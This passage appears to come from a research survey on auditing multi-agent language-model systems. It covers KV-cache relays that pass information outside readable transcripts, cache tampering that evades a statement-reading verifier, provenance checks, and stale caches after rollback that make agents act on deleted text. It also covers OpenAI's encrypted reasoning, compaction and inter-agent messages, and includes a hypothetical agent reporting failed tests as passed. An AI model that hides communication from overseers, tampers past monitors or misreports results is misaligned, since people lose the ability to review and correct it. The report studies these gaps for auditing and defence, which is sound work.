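With a mismatched cache, Qwen3-8B scored 11%, well below chance. About 64% of its answers matched the facts for the other question, so the receiver was evidently using the cache. Its transcript would contain a question about meaningless strings and a confident answer, but nothing to show how the receiver got from one to the other.

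A reviewer who also had the sender's transcript could still find the facts, since the sender had read them as text. Cheng and colleagues also ran a version of LatentMAS that keeps only the latent steps and discards the keys and values of the prompts. Accuracy fell to about 3.5% with both true and mismatched caches. This suggests that the keys and values of the sender's prompt had carried the facts, rather than its latent steps, although most outputs in that version were too garbled to score.

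### Ordinary benchmarks

The results were very different for questions the receiver could attempt alone. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over three runs for the invented facts and five for the benchmarks, with 500 questions per run.

| What the receiver gets | Invented facts | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cache | 100% | 93.7% | 96.6% | 75.2% |
| Another question's cache | 11.1% | 93.7% | 97.0% | 74.8% |
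| Zeros | 1.8% | 93.0% | 96.2% | 60.5% |
| Random numbers | not tested | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| No cache | not tested | 93.0% | 96.6% | 64.2% |

On all three benchmarks, the receiver did about as well with a cache from the wrong question as with one from the right question. The random cache ruined its answers, so the cache did affect the computation.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether they could rule out a difference of more than 2.8 percentage points, since a small observed difference can also occur when a sample is too small to reveal a real effect. They set this limit in advance, using the average gain that Zou and colleagues report over text agents. They could rule out a difference that large for all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, though the true cache had a 1.5-point advantage in one of them, Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. The two tests on Mistral-Nemo-12B showed no advantage for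 the true cache but were too noisy to establish equivalence.

The 2.8-point limit is wide for these benchmarks. Zou and colleagues report gains over text agents of −1.6 to +2.3 points on them, so a true effect of that size could fit within the limit. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, the data are precise enough to exclude the reported 1.5-point gain. On MedQA, the uncertainty is several times the reported gain of 0.3 points. LatentMAS's biggest gains were on programming tasks, which Cheng and colleagues didn't test because those benchmarks have too few problems for their design. Zhang and Emu, who audited LatentMAS at about the same time, also concluded that overall accuracy doesn't show what a latent message contributes.

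### The MedQA case

On MedQA, swapping in the cache from another patient's case lowered accuracy by just 0.4 points, so the sender's work on the actual case contributed little to the receiver's accuracy. Filling the cache with zeros lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 60.5%. A researcher who tried only the zero-filled cache might wrongly conclude that the sender's work added 14.7 points.

Cheng and colleagues used the condition without any cache to break the loss down:

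$$14.7 \approx 0.4 + 10.6 + 3.7.$$

The first part is the benefit of receiving the cache for the right question. The second is the benefit of receiving some real cache rather than none. The third is the harm from the zeros, since the receiver did better with no cache than with one filled with zeros.

At least part of the 10.6 points comes from formatting. Without a cache, the scoring program couldn't read 554 of the receiver's 2,500 answers and counted them as wrong. With the true cache, only 34 were unreadable. Of the readable answers, 82% were right without a cache and 76% with the true cache. This comparison could be biased against the cache, because the unreadable answers may have been to harder questions. Still, the cache may have mainly helped the receiver finish its answers in the expected form.

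In other cases the receiver did better without a cache. Qwen3-4B scored 95.6% on ARC-Challenge alone and 88.3% with the true cache. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 93.0% without a cache, while Zou and colleagues report 81.1% for a single agent. The two studies used different questions, but Cheng and colleagues also kept the prompt that LatentMAS gives its last agent, so that prompt may account for a good deal of the 14.6% headline gain.

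### Two other relays

Cache-to-Cache connects different models through a trained projector, a small network that converts the sender's cache into the receiver's format and merges it with the receiver's own. Its main published comparisons use a very small receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, and the paper reports that the gains shrink with larger receivers. KVComm scores each layer by its depth and by how much attention it attracts on sample questions, then sends only the top 30%. Its code always adds the first layer, so it sends 11 of 36 layers for Qwen3-8B.

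Cheng and colleagues ran both through the invented-facts test, with Qwen3-8B as the receiver each time.

| What the receiver gets | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cache | 100% | 31.6% | 23.0% |
| Another question's cache | 11.1% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
| Cache with irrelevant facts | 24.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Zeros | 1.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

KVComm transferred some of the facts. It beat the mismatched cache by 7 to 11 points in every run, though the researchers had chosen its layers using questions of the same kind, which should have helped it. They detected no transfer with Cache-to-Cache. Its projector clearly affected the receiver, because zeros gave a much lower score, but which facts the sender had read made no detectable difference. Placing the facts in the receiver's prompt gave almost perfect scores with both systems, so the task wasn't the obstacle.

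These figures come from one setting of each system and aren't a ranking of the three designs. The Cache-to-Cache test used Qwen2.5-7B as the sender, and that pairing appears in the original evaluation only as one point on a chart. The developers may have trained the projector on text unlike the invented facts, but a repeat of the test with ordinary sentences also found no transfer.

LatentMAS doesn't work on every model either. Zou and colleagues report that it slightly outperformed text agents on Llama-3.2-3B. But when Cheng and colleagues ran the released code on that model, all 100 outputs in a trial were repeated fragments. They traced the failure to a step that shrinks the hidden states by a factor of about 83 before feeding them back.

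For a reviewer, the risk depends on what each agent already knows. If all the agents have the same question and documents, the relayed cache may add almost nothing specific to the case. But if one agent has read something the others haven't, its cache can pass all of it on without any message.

### Agents with different evidence

Brito and Baquero, who also tested methods of merging caches from two agents, study this second situation in *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026). They gave each of several "specialist" agents some shared information and some that no other specialist had. Each specialist wrote a short public statement and also passed its whole cache to a coordinator, which answered the question. In the text version, the coordinator got only the statements. A separate verifier read the statements and could exclude a specialist.

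With Qwen3-4B, the coordinator's answer exactly matched the correct one on 22 of 65 questions (33.8%) with caches and 15 (23.1%) with text, a difference that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.14). The advantage of caches was slightly clearer on a score that gives credit for partly correct answers. Larger tests provide better evidence for this advantage. On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, Qwen3-4B scored 45.0% with caches and 24.4% with text, and Qwen3-8B scored 52.8% and 37.8%.

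The cache includes everything a specialist read, while a short statement leaves out most of it, so the two methods don't send the same information. When the researchers put all the evidence for the 65 questions into one model's prompt as text, the model got 18 right. That is too close to the 22 right with caches to show that caches beat the complete text.

For each question, the relay took an estimated 2.4 seconds, compared with 3.0 for text, but moved an average of 279 MB of cache. At 147,456 bytes per token, that is about 1,900 tokens, which would take up less than 10 kB as text.

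### When the statement and the cache disagree

Each specialist in this system communicates through a KV cache and a public statement, and nothing ensures that the two match. Brito and Baquero altered one specialist's cache and left its public statement unchanged. Some alterations had almost no effect, while others reduced the coordinator's exact-match score from 32.3% in an untampered run to zero.

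The verifier missed the altered caches because it read only the statements, which still looked plausible. With the verifier running, the coordinator scored about 14% to 15% under the two most destructive alterations. The verifier was also poor at judging the statements themselves. When some specialists made deliberately false claims, it excluded 33 of 65 dishonest specialists and 89 of 188 honest ones.

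Checking the numbers in the cache worked better against crude alterations. A simple test for abnormally large values caught all of the crudest ones and excluded no honest specialist, but it caught none of the alterations that Brito and Baquero had designed to look statistically normal. One of these, which required access to the coordinator's weights, reduced exact matches to 7.7%. A trained detector did no better against an attacker who took it into account, and excluding a specialist at random gave slightly higher accuracy. These are small experiments with one model family, but they suggest that a reviewer can't assume a cache is unaltered because its values look normal.

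### Proving where a cache came from

Brito and Baquero get their best results from a method that ignores the meaning of the cache. The sender attaches a manifest, a short record protected by a code that depends on a secret key $k$:

$$\text{code} = \text{HMAC}_k(\text{sender, session, model, hash of statement, cache format, hash of cache}).$$

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and changing even one number in the cache gives a completely different fingerprint. HMAC is a standard way of combining data with a key so that nobody without the key can produce the right code. The receiver computes the fingerprint of the cache that arrives, recalculates the code, and rejects the cache if the result differs from the code it received.

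In a replay of recorded handovers, this check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The original runs hadn't saved the full caches, so the replay compared their recorded identities and descriptions. Separate tests on actual cache data confirmed that the check rejects a cache if even a single value has changed.

The check protects a cache from when the sender signs it until the receiver uses it. However, a compromised specialist with its own key can produce a harmful cache and sign it, and the code will be valid. The manifest also ties the public statement to the cache, which shows that one specialist sent both together, but not that they have the same meaning.

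After a failed check, the system can either drop the specialist or use the specialist's written statement in place of the cache. On the 65 questions, dropping the specialist gave 33.8% exact matches, while using the written statement gave 18.5%. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the written statement did slightly better, at 46% against 45%.

An auditor could use stored manifests to confirm that a saved cache is the one an agent received. The manifests would be less useful for checking a replay, because a rounding difference in one number would change the fingerprint. Outside auditors would also need the HMAC key, which would let them forge codes as well as check them. Signing with a private key and giving auditors only the public key would avoid this.

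KVMARK, by Beheshti and Xu, marks the cache so that tampering can be detected. Before a handover, the sender makes tiny changes to selected keys and values, in a pattern that depends on its secret key and the input text. A central verifier, run by the system's operator, checks for the pattern, which weakens or disappears if someone has altered the cache.

Beheshti and Xu report that the verifier gave the right result in 1,500 handovers with no false alarms. The watermark didn't significantly affect the agents' accuracy, which was 92.4% on GSM8K with the watermark and 92.0% without. In one test, the verifier identified all 17 layers that an attacker had altered and didn't flag any of the other 19.

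| | Signed manifest | KVMARK |
|---|---|---|
| Where the evidence is | In a record beside the cache | In the numbers of the cache |
| Changes the cache | No | Slightly |
| Detects a change to one number | Yes | Not designed to |
| Shows which layers changed | No, with one fingerprint for the whole cache | Yes |
| Can check an earlier agent's part of a combined cache | Only with a separate record for that part | Yes, tested over three handovers |

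Beheshti and Xu present KVMARK as an answer to the manifest's main weakness, arguing that a compromised agent can't produce a valid watermark without the secret key. But in their design each agent holds its own key, so a compromised agent could watermark a harmful cache. They acknowledge in their threat model that later checks address this case only partially. Neither method lets a reviewer see what the cache means to the agent that reads it.

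### Who could run a cache relay

All the agents in these experiments ran on open-weight models, and Brito and Baquero state that they tested no production services, so the experiments can't show whether any company passes caches between agents in a commercial product. Some of the necessary infrastructure already exists for other reasons. Serving systems such as DistServe and Mooncake split the work on one request between machines or manage caches as stored objects.

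A deployer that hosts its own model can try a KV-cache relay now, because the code for LatentMAS is public and runs with Hugging Face's library and vLLM. It could also log the caches, or at least record each handover and the full input of every agent. A deployer using a closed model through an ordinary text interface can't build a relay, because the cache never leaves the provider's machines. If the provider built one, an outside auditor would need the provider's records to trace what one agent passed to another.

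## An experiment on deleted text that survives in the cache

An agent can act on text that is missing from its log even if no other agent is involved. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines what happens when an application deletes part of a conversation but keeps the KV cache computed from it. Later tokens still attend to the deleted part. The transcript accurately records what remains of the conversation, but a reviewer who relies on it will be wrong about what the agent was acting on.

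### How the fault arises

Agents often abandon a step they have tried. For example, an agent might look up a document and propose a step based on it, and the user might reject the proposal. The application then deletes this branch (the lookup and everything that followed from it) and continues from the last accepted point. Programmers call this a rollback.

If the application sends the model the whole remaining conversation on every turn, the deleted branch has no further effect. But some applications save time by keeping the session's cache and sending only the newest turn. Editing the list of messages doesn't change that cache, so the deleted branch's keys and values remain in it unless the application also resets it.

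Zhang and Yang call the missing guarantee "rollback consistency" and define it at two levels. Let $L^*$ be the transcript after the rollback, $\kappa(L^*)$ the cache that a fresh prefill of this transcript would produce, and $K'$ the cache the session actually holds. The strict version concerns the cache itself:

$$K' \equiv \kappa(L^*).$$

The weaker version concerns behaviour. If $f(K,x)$ is the action the model takes with cache $K$ and new input $x$, it requires

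$$f(K',x) = f(\kappa(L^*),x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

A session that meets the strict version also meets the weaker one. The reverse doesn't hold, because deleted text can remain in a model's cache without the model acting on it.

### Same tokens, different cache

To show that a cache caused an action, an experimenter has to rule out other ways the deleted text could have reached the model. In Zhang and Yang's test, an agent had to send a confidential report to the recipient named in its instructions. Earlier in the session, the application had explored and rejected a branch that named a different recipient. A simulated delivery tool recorded where the report went. The researchers compared four conditions.

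| Condition | What the cache holds | Tokens the model receives at the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Retained cache | Instructions, task, rejected branch | Final request |
| Rebuilt cache | Instructions, task | Final request |
| Full restart | Nothing | Instructions, task, final request |
| Text left in | Nothing | Instructions, task, rejected branch, final request |

The model receives exactly the same tokens at the decision whether the cache is retained or rebuilt. The researchers checked in every case that the unapproved recipient's name was not among these tokens. If the two runs end in different actions, the cache must have caused the difference.

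In one case with GLM-4-9B, the rejected branch was a firmly worded result from a directory lookup. The model sent the report to the approved finance desk when the cache was rebuilt, but to the unapproved recipient when the cache was retained. A reviewer of the retained-cache run would see an instruction naming the finance desk, a request to deliver the report, and a delivery to someone else, with nothing in between to explain it.

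Zhang and Yang repeated this with seven models, three sources for the rejected text (a document, a tool result and a user's message) and three strengths of wording, for a total of 63 combinations. The retained cache changed the recipient in 25 of them. The report never went to the wrong recipient with a rebuilt cache or a full restart, or in 63 matching runs where the rejected branch named the approved recipient.

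| Model | Wrong recipient, retained cache | Same, with a warning in the instructions | Same, rollback through LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | not tested |
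| Seed-OSS-36B | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | not tested |

In all 63 cells, the retained cache had the same effect as leaving the rejected text in the prompt, as expected, since reusing a cache gives the same result as processing its text again. So the 25 cells mostly measure how readily these models follow a stray statement in their context. They don't measure how often the fault occurs, because the deleted branch was still in the cache in all 63 cells, including those of the three models that never acted on it.

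An agent can therefore pass an auditor's behavioural test and still have the fault. Zhang and Yang add that a model's resistance could disappear with the next prompt or round of fine-tuning. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Checking other explanations

The rejected branch makes the retained cache longer than the rebuilt one, so the final request comes at a later position. To test whether position or length mattered, the researchers replaced only the tokens that named the unapproved recipient with the same number of neutral tokens and recomputed the cache. Every other token and position stayed the same. The wrong deliveries fell from 25 to zero, so the deleted name had changed the action.

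The main tests used greedy decoding, which could hide a near-tie between the two recipients. When the researchers sampled from Phi-3.5-mini instead, it chose the wrong recipient in 358 of 360 runs with the retained cache and in none of 360 with the rebuilt one.

The effect extends beyond choosing a recipient for a message. Across five kinds of action, including payments and file deletion, the retained cache changed the outcome in 128 of 180 cells on the four susceptible models. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, failed in all nine cells of the original task.

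The study is a preprint, and the 63 cells are variations on a single artificial task. The test requires control over the cache, so all the models are open-weight, and none has more than 36 billion parameters. The researchers set up the retained caches themselves, so the results show what happens once an application has the fault, not how many applications have it.

### The fault in ordinary software

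Zhang and Yang next built a small application that manages sessions in the usual way, with functions to begin, explore, reject and decide. A version that kept its cache after a rejection gave the same 25 wrong deliveries. They also reproduced the fault with the default cache in Hugging Face's library, without editing the cache directly. They describe this as the library's documented way of reusing a cache. But the chat example in Hugging Face's *Cache strategies* passes the whole conversation along with the cache on every turn, while Zhang and Yang passed only the new turn. Their result may therefore not apply to a program that copies the example.

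Zhang and Yang ran a more demanding test with LangGraph, a popular library for building agents. LangGraph saves a checkpoint of the agent's messages at each step and lets a developer continue from an earlier one. They used this function to remove the rejected branch and confirmed that the unapproved name was in the saved messages before the rollback but not after it. The agent still sent the report to the wrong recipient in 25 of 45 cells across five models. When they also rebuilt the cache as part of the rollback, the number fell to zero.

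LangGraph managed messages as designed, but Zhang and Yang had connected it to a session cache that it doesn't control. "Rollback" is a loose description of the function, which creates a new branch and leaves the original history intact, according to LangChain's official guide, *Use time-travel*. An investigator may therefore still find the rejected text in older checkpoints, even though it is missing from the current conversation.

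There is some evidence of the fault in software that the researchers didn't write. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, tested the deletion function of an archived chat application for the model ChatGLM2. Deleting a turn removed it from the visible conversation, but the cache still matched the version that included it in all nine conditions tested.

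### Three repairs

Zhang and Yang tried three ways of resetting the cache during a rollback:

- **Rebuild:** run a new prefill on the transcript that remains.
- **Truncate:** cut the cache back to the length it had before the rejected branch.
- **Restore:** reload a copy of the cache saved before the branch began.

Each repair eliminated the wrong deliveries in all 36 cells on the four susceptible models. Truncation works because later tokens don't change earlier entries in the cache. It wouldn't work on layers that keep a running state instead of separate entries, so hybrid models, which include such layers, would need one of the other two repairs. Zhang and Yang left hybrid models out of their tests.

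Clearing every cache on the server also works, but it slows the service for every other user. Zhang and Yang estimate that this adds 6,481 milliseconds of computation on a server with 64 customers, compared with 101 milliseconds for rebuilding only the affected session. They extrapolated these figures from measurements on one serving engine.

When Zhang and colleagues made the ChatGLM2 application empty its cache after a deletion, the model also lost the turns the user had kept, because the application still sent only the current turn. Rebuilding the cache from the kept turns removed the deleted text without losing the rest of the conversation.

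Adding a warning to the agent's instructions was much less effective. When Zhang and Yang told the models to ignore anything from a rejected branch, the wrong deliveries fell only from 25 to 14. Nothing in the cache marks a passage as rejected, so the model can't identify which text the warning refers to.

### Why prefix caches are exempt

Most large-scale serving software reuses caches in a way that avoids this fault. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes the method. The server divides the cache into blocks of, say, 16 tokens and gives block $i$ the label

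$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{tokens}_i, \text{extras}_i),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and the extras identify things like attached images. Because each label includes the one before it, it depends on every token up to the end of its block.

Suppose a conversation has 160 tokens and the application deletes tokens 97 to 128. The next request contains the same first 96 tokens, so the server reuses blocks 1 to 6. Block 7 now starts with different text and gets a different label, as does every block after it. The server computes those blocks again from the text it received. The old blocks may stay in memory for a while, but the new request can't reach them.

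Zhang and Yang classify vLLM and SGLang as safe from this fault for that reason. The fault can affect systems where an application keeps a handle, a reference to one session's cache, and adds new turns to whatever the cache contains. Zhang and Yang classify commercial providers' caches as unknown because they are hidden. According to vLLM, OpenAI and Anthropic use prefix caching on their public services, which would make those caches safe, but customers can't inspect the servers to confirm this.

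Matching the tokens doesn't prevent every cache error. Zhang and colleagues interrupted the loading of a shared 256-token prefix into vLLM after 128 tokens. Under one of vLLM's two settings for failed loads, its index still listed all 256 tokens, and the next customer's request used the 128 unfilled positions. In all ten runs, the agent wrote a valid-looking tool call that named the wrong customer. The researchers didn't execute the calls, which contained none of the other customer's private data. With the other setting, all 30 runs were clean.

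The weights can also differ. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) finds that three connectors for sharing caches between servers omit the version of the weights from their labels. One version of a model could therefore receive keys and values computed by another, even when the tokens match exactly.

### What an auditor would have to record

Readers of a standard log of prompts, outputs and tool calls can't detect a retained cache, because the log of a faulty run has the same format and inputs as the log of a correct one. The model's action may look odd, but that could have many other causes.

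*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that each rollback produce a record linking the restored transcript to the identifiers of the session and cache on the server. A simple program can then flag cases where the transcript has gone back to an earlier version but the cache hasn't. OpenTelemetry's format, a common standard for logging AI agents, has no field for this link.

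Shah and Kathrotia tested their full set of records on 240 simulated runs. Half the runs had one of six kinds of planted fault, including a cache left over after a rollback. Checks based on these records caught 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 23.3% for the OpenTelemetry format. The researchers designed both the faults and the records, so a high score was likely. The experiment is better evidence that the records add little overhead, since a rollback record took up 479 bytes on average and added about 15 microseconds.

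An identifier shows which cache the server used, but not what the cache contained. A deployer that runs its own model could also log a hash of the tokens the cache was computed from at every call, built block by block like vLLM's labels. After a rollback, this hash should equal the hash of the remaining transcript. Unlike the fingerprints in signed manifests, it depends only on tokens, so rounding differences wouldn't affect it. *KV-LTM* (2026), a design for storing caches between sessions, keeps separate hashes of the text and the cache, and a third that identifies the model.

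A hash of the tokens wouldn't have exposed the interrupted load, because the tokens were correct even though the stored keys and values were wrong. Zhang and colleagues considered several ways to detect such errors. Comparing the output with a clean run is unreliable, since some fault-free runs also diverged, at the 30th token, because the server had processed several requests together. Counts of cache hits show only that the index listed an entry. The server's own records of which blocks it had finished writing were more useful, and reading them took about 26 microseconds per step. Hashing the stored keys and values is the most direct check, but it raised average latency by 4.3% for one layer and 26.3% for all 28.

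If the model runs behind a provider's interface, the deployer can't record any of this. Shah and Kathrotia suggest that the deployer log the cache state as unknown and, after a rollback, resend the remaining conversation in a way that prevents the server from reusing old state.

An outside auditor depends on what the deployer has kept, and the most valuable item is the rejected text. A retained cache has the same effect as leaving that text in the prompt, so an auditor with only black-box access could query the model with and without the text and see which version leads to the recorded action. This test could show that a retained cache would explain the action, but the auditor would still need a record from whoever ran the server to confirm that the session had kept one.

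## What deployed systems expose and what providers read

An auditor working from a deployer's records can see only the parts of a run that the provider sent the deployer. OpenAI's interface for agents sends some text that the deployer can read and some that the deployer can only store and send back. The hidden states and KV cache stay on the provider's machines, where the provider can examine them. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published studies of how they do this.

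### What OpenAI's interface returns

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex runs on the developer's computer and calls OpenAI's models through the Responses API. Each request is a list of items, such as instructions, tool definitions, user messages and tool results. The server returns new items, which Codex adds to the list for the next request.

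In one of Bolin's examples, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a README file. The model returns a reasoning item and then a tool call that prints the file. The developer can read the whole tool call but only a short summary of the reasoning, because the full reasoning text is encrypted in a field called `encrypted_content`. Codex runs the command and sends the output back with the earlier items, including the encrypted text, so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

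| Item | What the deployer can read | What OpenAI encrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Final message | All of it | Nothing |
| Tool call and result | All of it | Nothing |
| Reasoning | A summary | The reasoning text |
| Compaction item | That a compaction took place | The shortened history |
| Message between agents | Sender and recipient | The message |

OpenAI's guides do not describe any of these items as hidden states or a KV cache, although the contents of the compaction item are uncertain. Each response comes with usage figures, including cached-token counts.

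The format for text output also has a field for token probabilities, which is empty in the example in OpenAI's guide to running several agents. When the field is filled, it gives the deployer information about the computation that a plain transcript lacks. In the larger models in Roy and colleagues' trivia experiments, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than probes did.

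Even a deployer that logs every item doesn't have the exact sequence of tokens the model processed. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server turns the list of items into a prompt. The server decides the order of the first three parts, supplies one of them (the system message), and converts the text into tokens. When a deployer uses several agents, the server also adds instructions, though OpenAI publishes their wording. A replay needs the exact tokens, so the deployer's log wouldn't be enough even if OpenAI released the weights.

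### Encrypted text is still text

OpenAI's server can decrypt the reasoning when the customer's software sends it back for the model to use again. One purpose of this is to support zero data retention, an option under which OpenAI doesn't store a customer's data. The software of customers who choose it keeps the encrypted reasoning between requests. Bolin says that OpenAI does keep these customers' decryption keys.

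An investigator would therefore need help from both the deployer and OpenAI to read the evidence from one of these runs. The deployer can't read the string without OpenAI's key, and OpenAI no longer stores the string, so the deployer must have kept it.

A service also needs the right key to decrypt a saved reasoning item. LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests between model services, investigated a fault affecting customers who spread requests over several regions. A service in one Azure region encrypted a reasoning item with one organisation's key. The router then sent the follow-up request to another region, where the service failed to decrypt the item because it used a different organisation's key. A deployer can therefore be unable to use its own saved item if its next request goes through a different account.

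Encrypted reasoning and hidden states are both unreadable in a log, but decrypting the reasoning gives text that a person can read and quote. A hidden state contains no text to recover, so even the provider needs a probe or a verbalizer to interpret it, and those tools make mistakes. OpenAI could decrypt the reasoning for an auditor without any new research, but an auditor given the hidden states from the same run would still have to work out what they represented.

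### The compaction item

Early versions of Codex shortened the history of a long session to a summary that developers could read. According to Bolin, the user typed a command, the model wrote the summary, and Codex used that message as the start of the new history. A developer could notice if the summary left out something important.

Codex now automatically calls a compaction function in the Responses API when the history passes a set length. Bolin writes that the result includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the original conversation. According to earlier OpenAI documentation, quoted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, user messages stay unchanged. The encrypted item replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and earlier encrypted reasoning.

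Suppose a coding agent runs a test suite early in a long session and three tests fail. After a compaction, the agent reports that every test passed. A deployer that saved the original items can look up the failed tests, but it can't check whether the compaction item recorded them. This makes it hard to tell whether the agent lost the result in compaction or had it and misreported it. The old readable summary would have made this easier.

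Some deployers may not have the original items either. According to OpenAI's November 2026 guide, software that sends the full list of items each time can drop everything before the latest compaction item to keep requests small and fast. A deployer that does this and uses its request history as its log would delete the readable tool results, so it would need to keep a separate copy for review.

The phrase "latent understanding" suggests that the item might contain internal state, but OpenAI's guides don't specify its format. The November guide calls the item "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", which could apply to text or vectors. There are three main possibilities.

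- **A KV cache.** A full cache is very unlikely because of its size. The guide's examples trigger compaction at 200,000 tokens. On a model like Qwen3-8B, the cache for that many tokens would take up 29.5 GB, and the deployer's software would have to send it back with every request.
- **A small set of vectors.** The model could compress the history into a few hundred vectors and read them in place of ordinary token embeddings. The published descriptions don't rule this out.
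- **A text summary.** The model could write a summary for its own later use, which OpenAI then encrypts.

Several details in the November guide suggest that at least part of the item is text. The guide calls the result of a manually triggered compaction "the summary" three times, a word that the April version, OpenAI's *Compaction*, doesn't use for it. Settings such as reasoning effort apply while the model produces this summary, which sounds like ordinary text generation. The guide also says that automatic compaction saves the definitions of tools added during the conversation, in order, inside the encrypted item. These definitions have to be exact, and text is the obvious way to store them.

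The difference matters for oversight inside OpenAI as well as outside it. OpenAI's staff and monitors can decrypt the item and read what the agent carried forward if it is text, but if it consists of vectors, decryption would give them only numbers. Long sessions may go through many compactions, so vectors could also carry reasoning from one context window to the next without any written step. That would resemble the rewritable store for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues found no bound on depth.

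Developers on the forum worried more about practical problems. One called compaction a form of lock-in, because a deployer that discards the original conversation can continue it only through OpenAI. The same developer recommended compacting only the oldest turns because customers can't observe the quality of the result. Another found that OpenAI's dashboard listed only the inputs and didn't report the compaction. This developer also said that the model accurately used information from the encrypted part in a later request. This one informal trial suggests that the item retained the information, but doesn't show in what form.

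### Encrypted instructions between Codex agents

In June 2026 OpenAI extended encryption to the instructions that Codex agents give each other, as its public code repository confirms. *Regression*, a complaint filed there by the user ignatremizov, identifies the change as "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads", which OpenAI merged on 5 June.

*Codex Is Still Open Source*, a July blog post, compares Codex's logs before and after a change that encrypted the instructions given to sub-agents. A developer could previously open the log and read an instruction such as "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." After the change, the log contained only an encrypted string. The Responses API encrypts the instruction before Codex receives it. Codex stores the string and sends it back when it starts the sub-agent, and the API decrypts it for the sub-agent's model. The public Codex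 code cannot recover the text.

The encryption covers starting a sub-agent, sending a message to an agent and giving an agent a follow-up task. Developers can still see the sub-agent's tool calls, commands, output and code changes, and the result it returns. Messages in the older multi-agent system remained readable.

The blog post points out that a missing instruction causes a different problem for a reviewer than missing reasoning text, because an instruction directs another agent while reasoning leads to the model's own answer. If a sub-agent deletes the wrong file, the reviewer needs to know whether the main agent asked for the deletion or the sub-agent misunderstood a correct request. The log shows when the sub-agent started and which command deleted the file, but the main agent's instruction is unreadable.

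At first, developers could avoid the encrypted system with some models. Vaughan (2026) reports that a Codex release on 14 July made it compulsory for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* adds that the smallest version, Luna, still used readable messages. Codex had also required encryption for GPT-5.5 for a while before OpenAI apparently reversed that. Some developers reported that sub-agents couldn't start their work because decryption failed, sometimes even when both agents used the same model.

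According to *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026), the complaint's author is Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat. He proposed keeping the encrypted delivery but also saving a readable copy of each instruction in the developer's local history. *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions*, a French report, quotes a user with a broader objection, that only the providers would be able to audit agents. It also says that some developers stopped using sub-agents or switched to open-source projects by other developers.

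When The Decoder reported on the change in July, OpenAI had confirmed it but not explained it. Community members suspected that OpenAI wanted to stop competitors from training models on the instructions. The Decoder thought privacy was an equally plausible reason, since OpenAI's interface already encrypted intermediate results so that its servers needn't store them as readable text. But privacy doesn't explain the lack of a local copy, because a copy on the developer's own computer wouldn't require OpenAI to store anything, and the developer already has any code or plans the instruction contains.

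In November, OpenAI still encrypted messages between agents in its public interface. Its guide describes a trial version that works with its GPT-5.6 models and several newer ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra. The log entry for a new sub-agent shows the name of its task and how much of the conversation it inherits, but the instruction is encrypted. Each message names its sender and recipient. Reasoning summaries, which are the readable part of a reasoning item, aren't available in this version.

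The format doesn't require encryption. OpenAI's September reference for agents allows the content they exchange to be "plaintext or encrypted". The November guide covers the interface rather than the Codex program, so it doesn't show whether Codex ever adopted Remizov's proposal.

These hidden messages are text, not internal state. According to the standing instructions OpenAI's server gives each agent, which OpenAI publishes, messages arrive with a type, a task name, a sender and a "payload text". The agents share one model, so a cache relay between them would be technically possible, but OpenAI doesn't document one. Saving a readable copy of the messages would solve the problem in Codex, whereas with a cache relay someone would first have to write or generate a description of the cache's contents.

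### Running an open-weight model instead

A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines assembles the prompt itself, so it can record the exact tokens and every instruction to a sub-agent. It can also export hidden states and the KV cache with Hugging Face's library. If it uses a ready-made server that returns only text, it has to add a step to capture hidden states and the cache.

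Storage is the main obstacle to keeping hidden states. One layer of Qwen3-8B produces 8,192 bytes of hidden state per token, or about 820 MB for a 100,000-token agent run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers wanted to train probes on prompts of up to a million tokens, but the hidden states from even a single layer didn't all fit in the memory of their accelerator chips. The researchers had to keep moving data in and out, which made training 22 times as expensive as it was with short prompts.

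A deployer can avoid most of this by running a probe as the model works and saving only the scores. A two-byte score for every token in a 100,000-token run takes up 200 kB, about half the size of the text. A probe covers only a property that somebody chose in advance, but if the deployer also keeps the full token record and the weights, it can recompute the hidden states later and run a different probe.

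### What Google DeepMind reads in Gemini

Providers of closed models use hidden states for several purposes. Anthropic examined them in its safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI runs probes on models in training. Kramár and colleagues describe using hidden states to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that Google DeepMind has put into public versions of Gemini.

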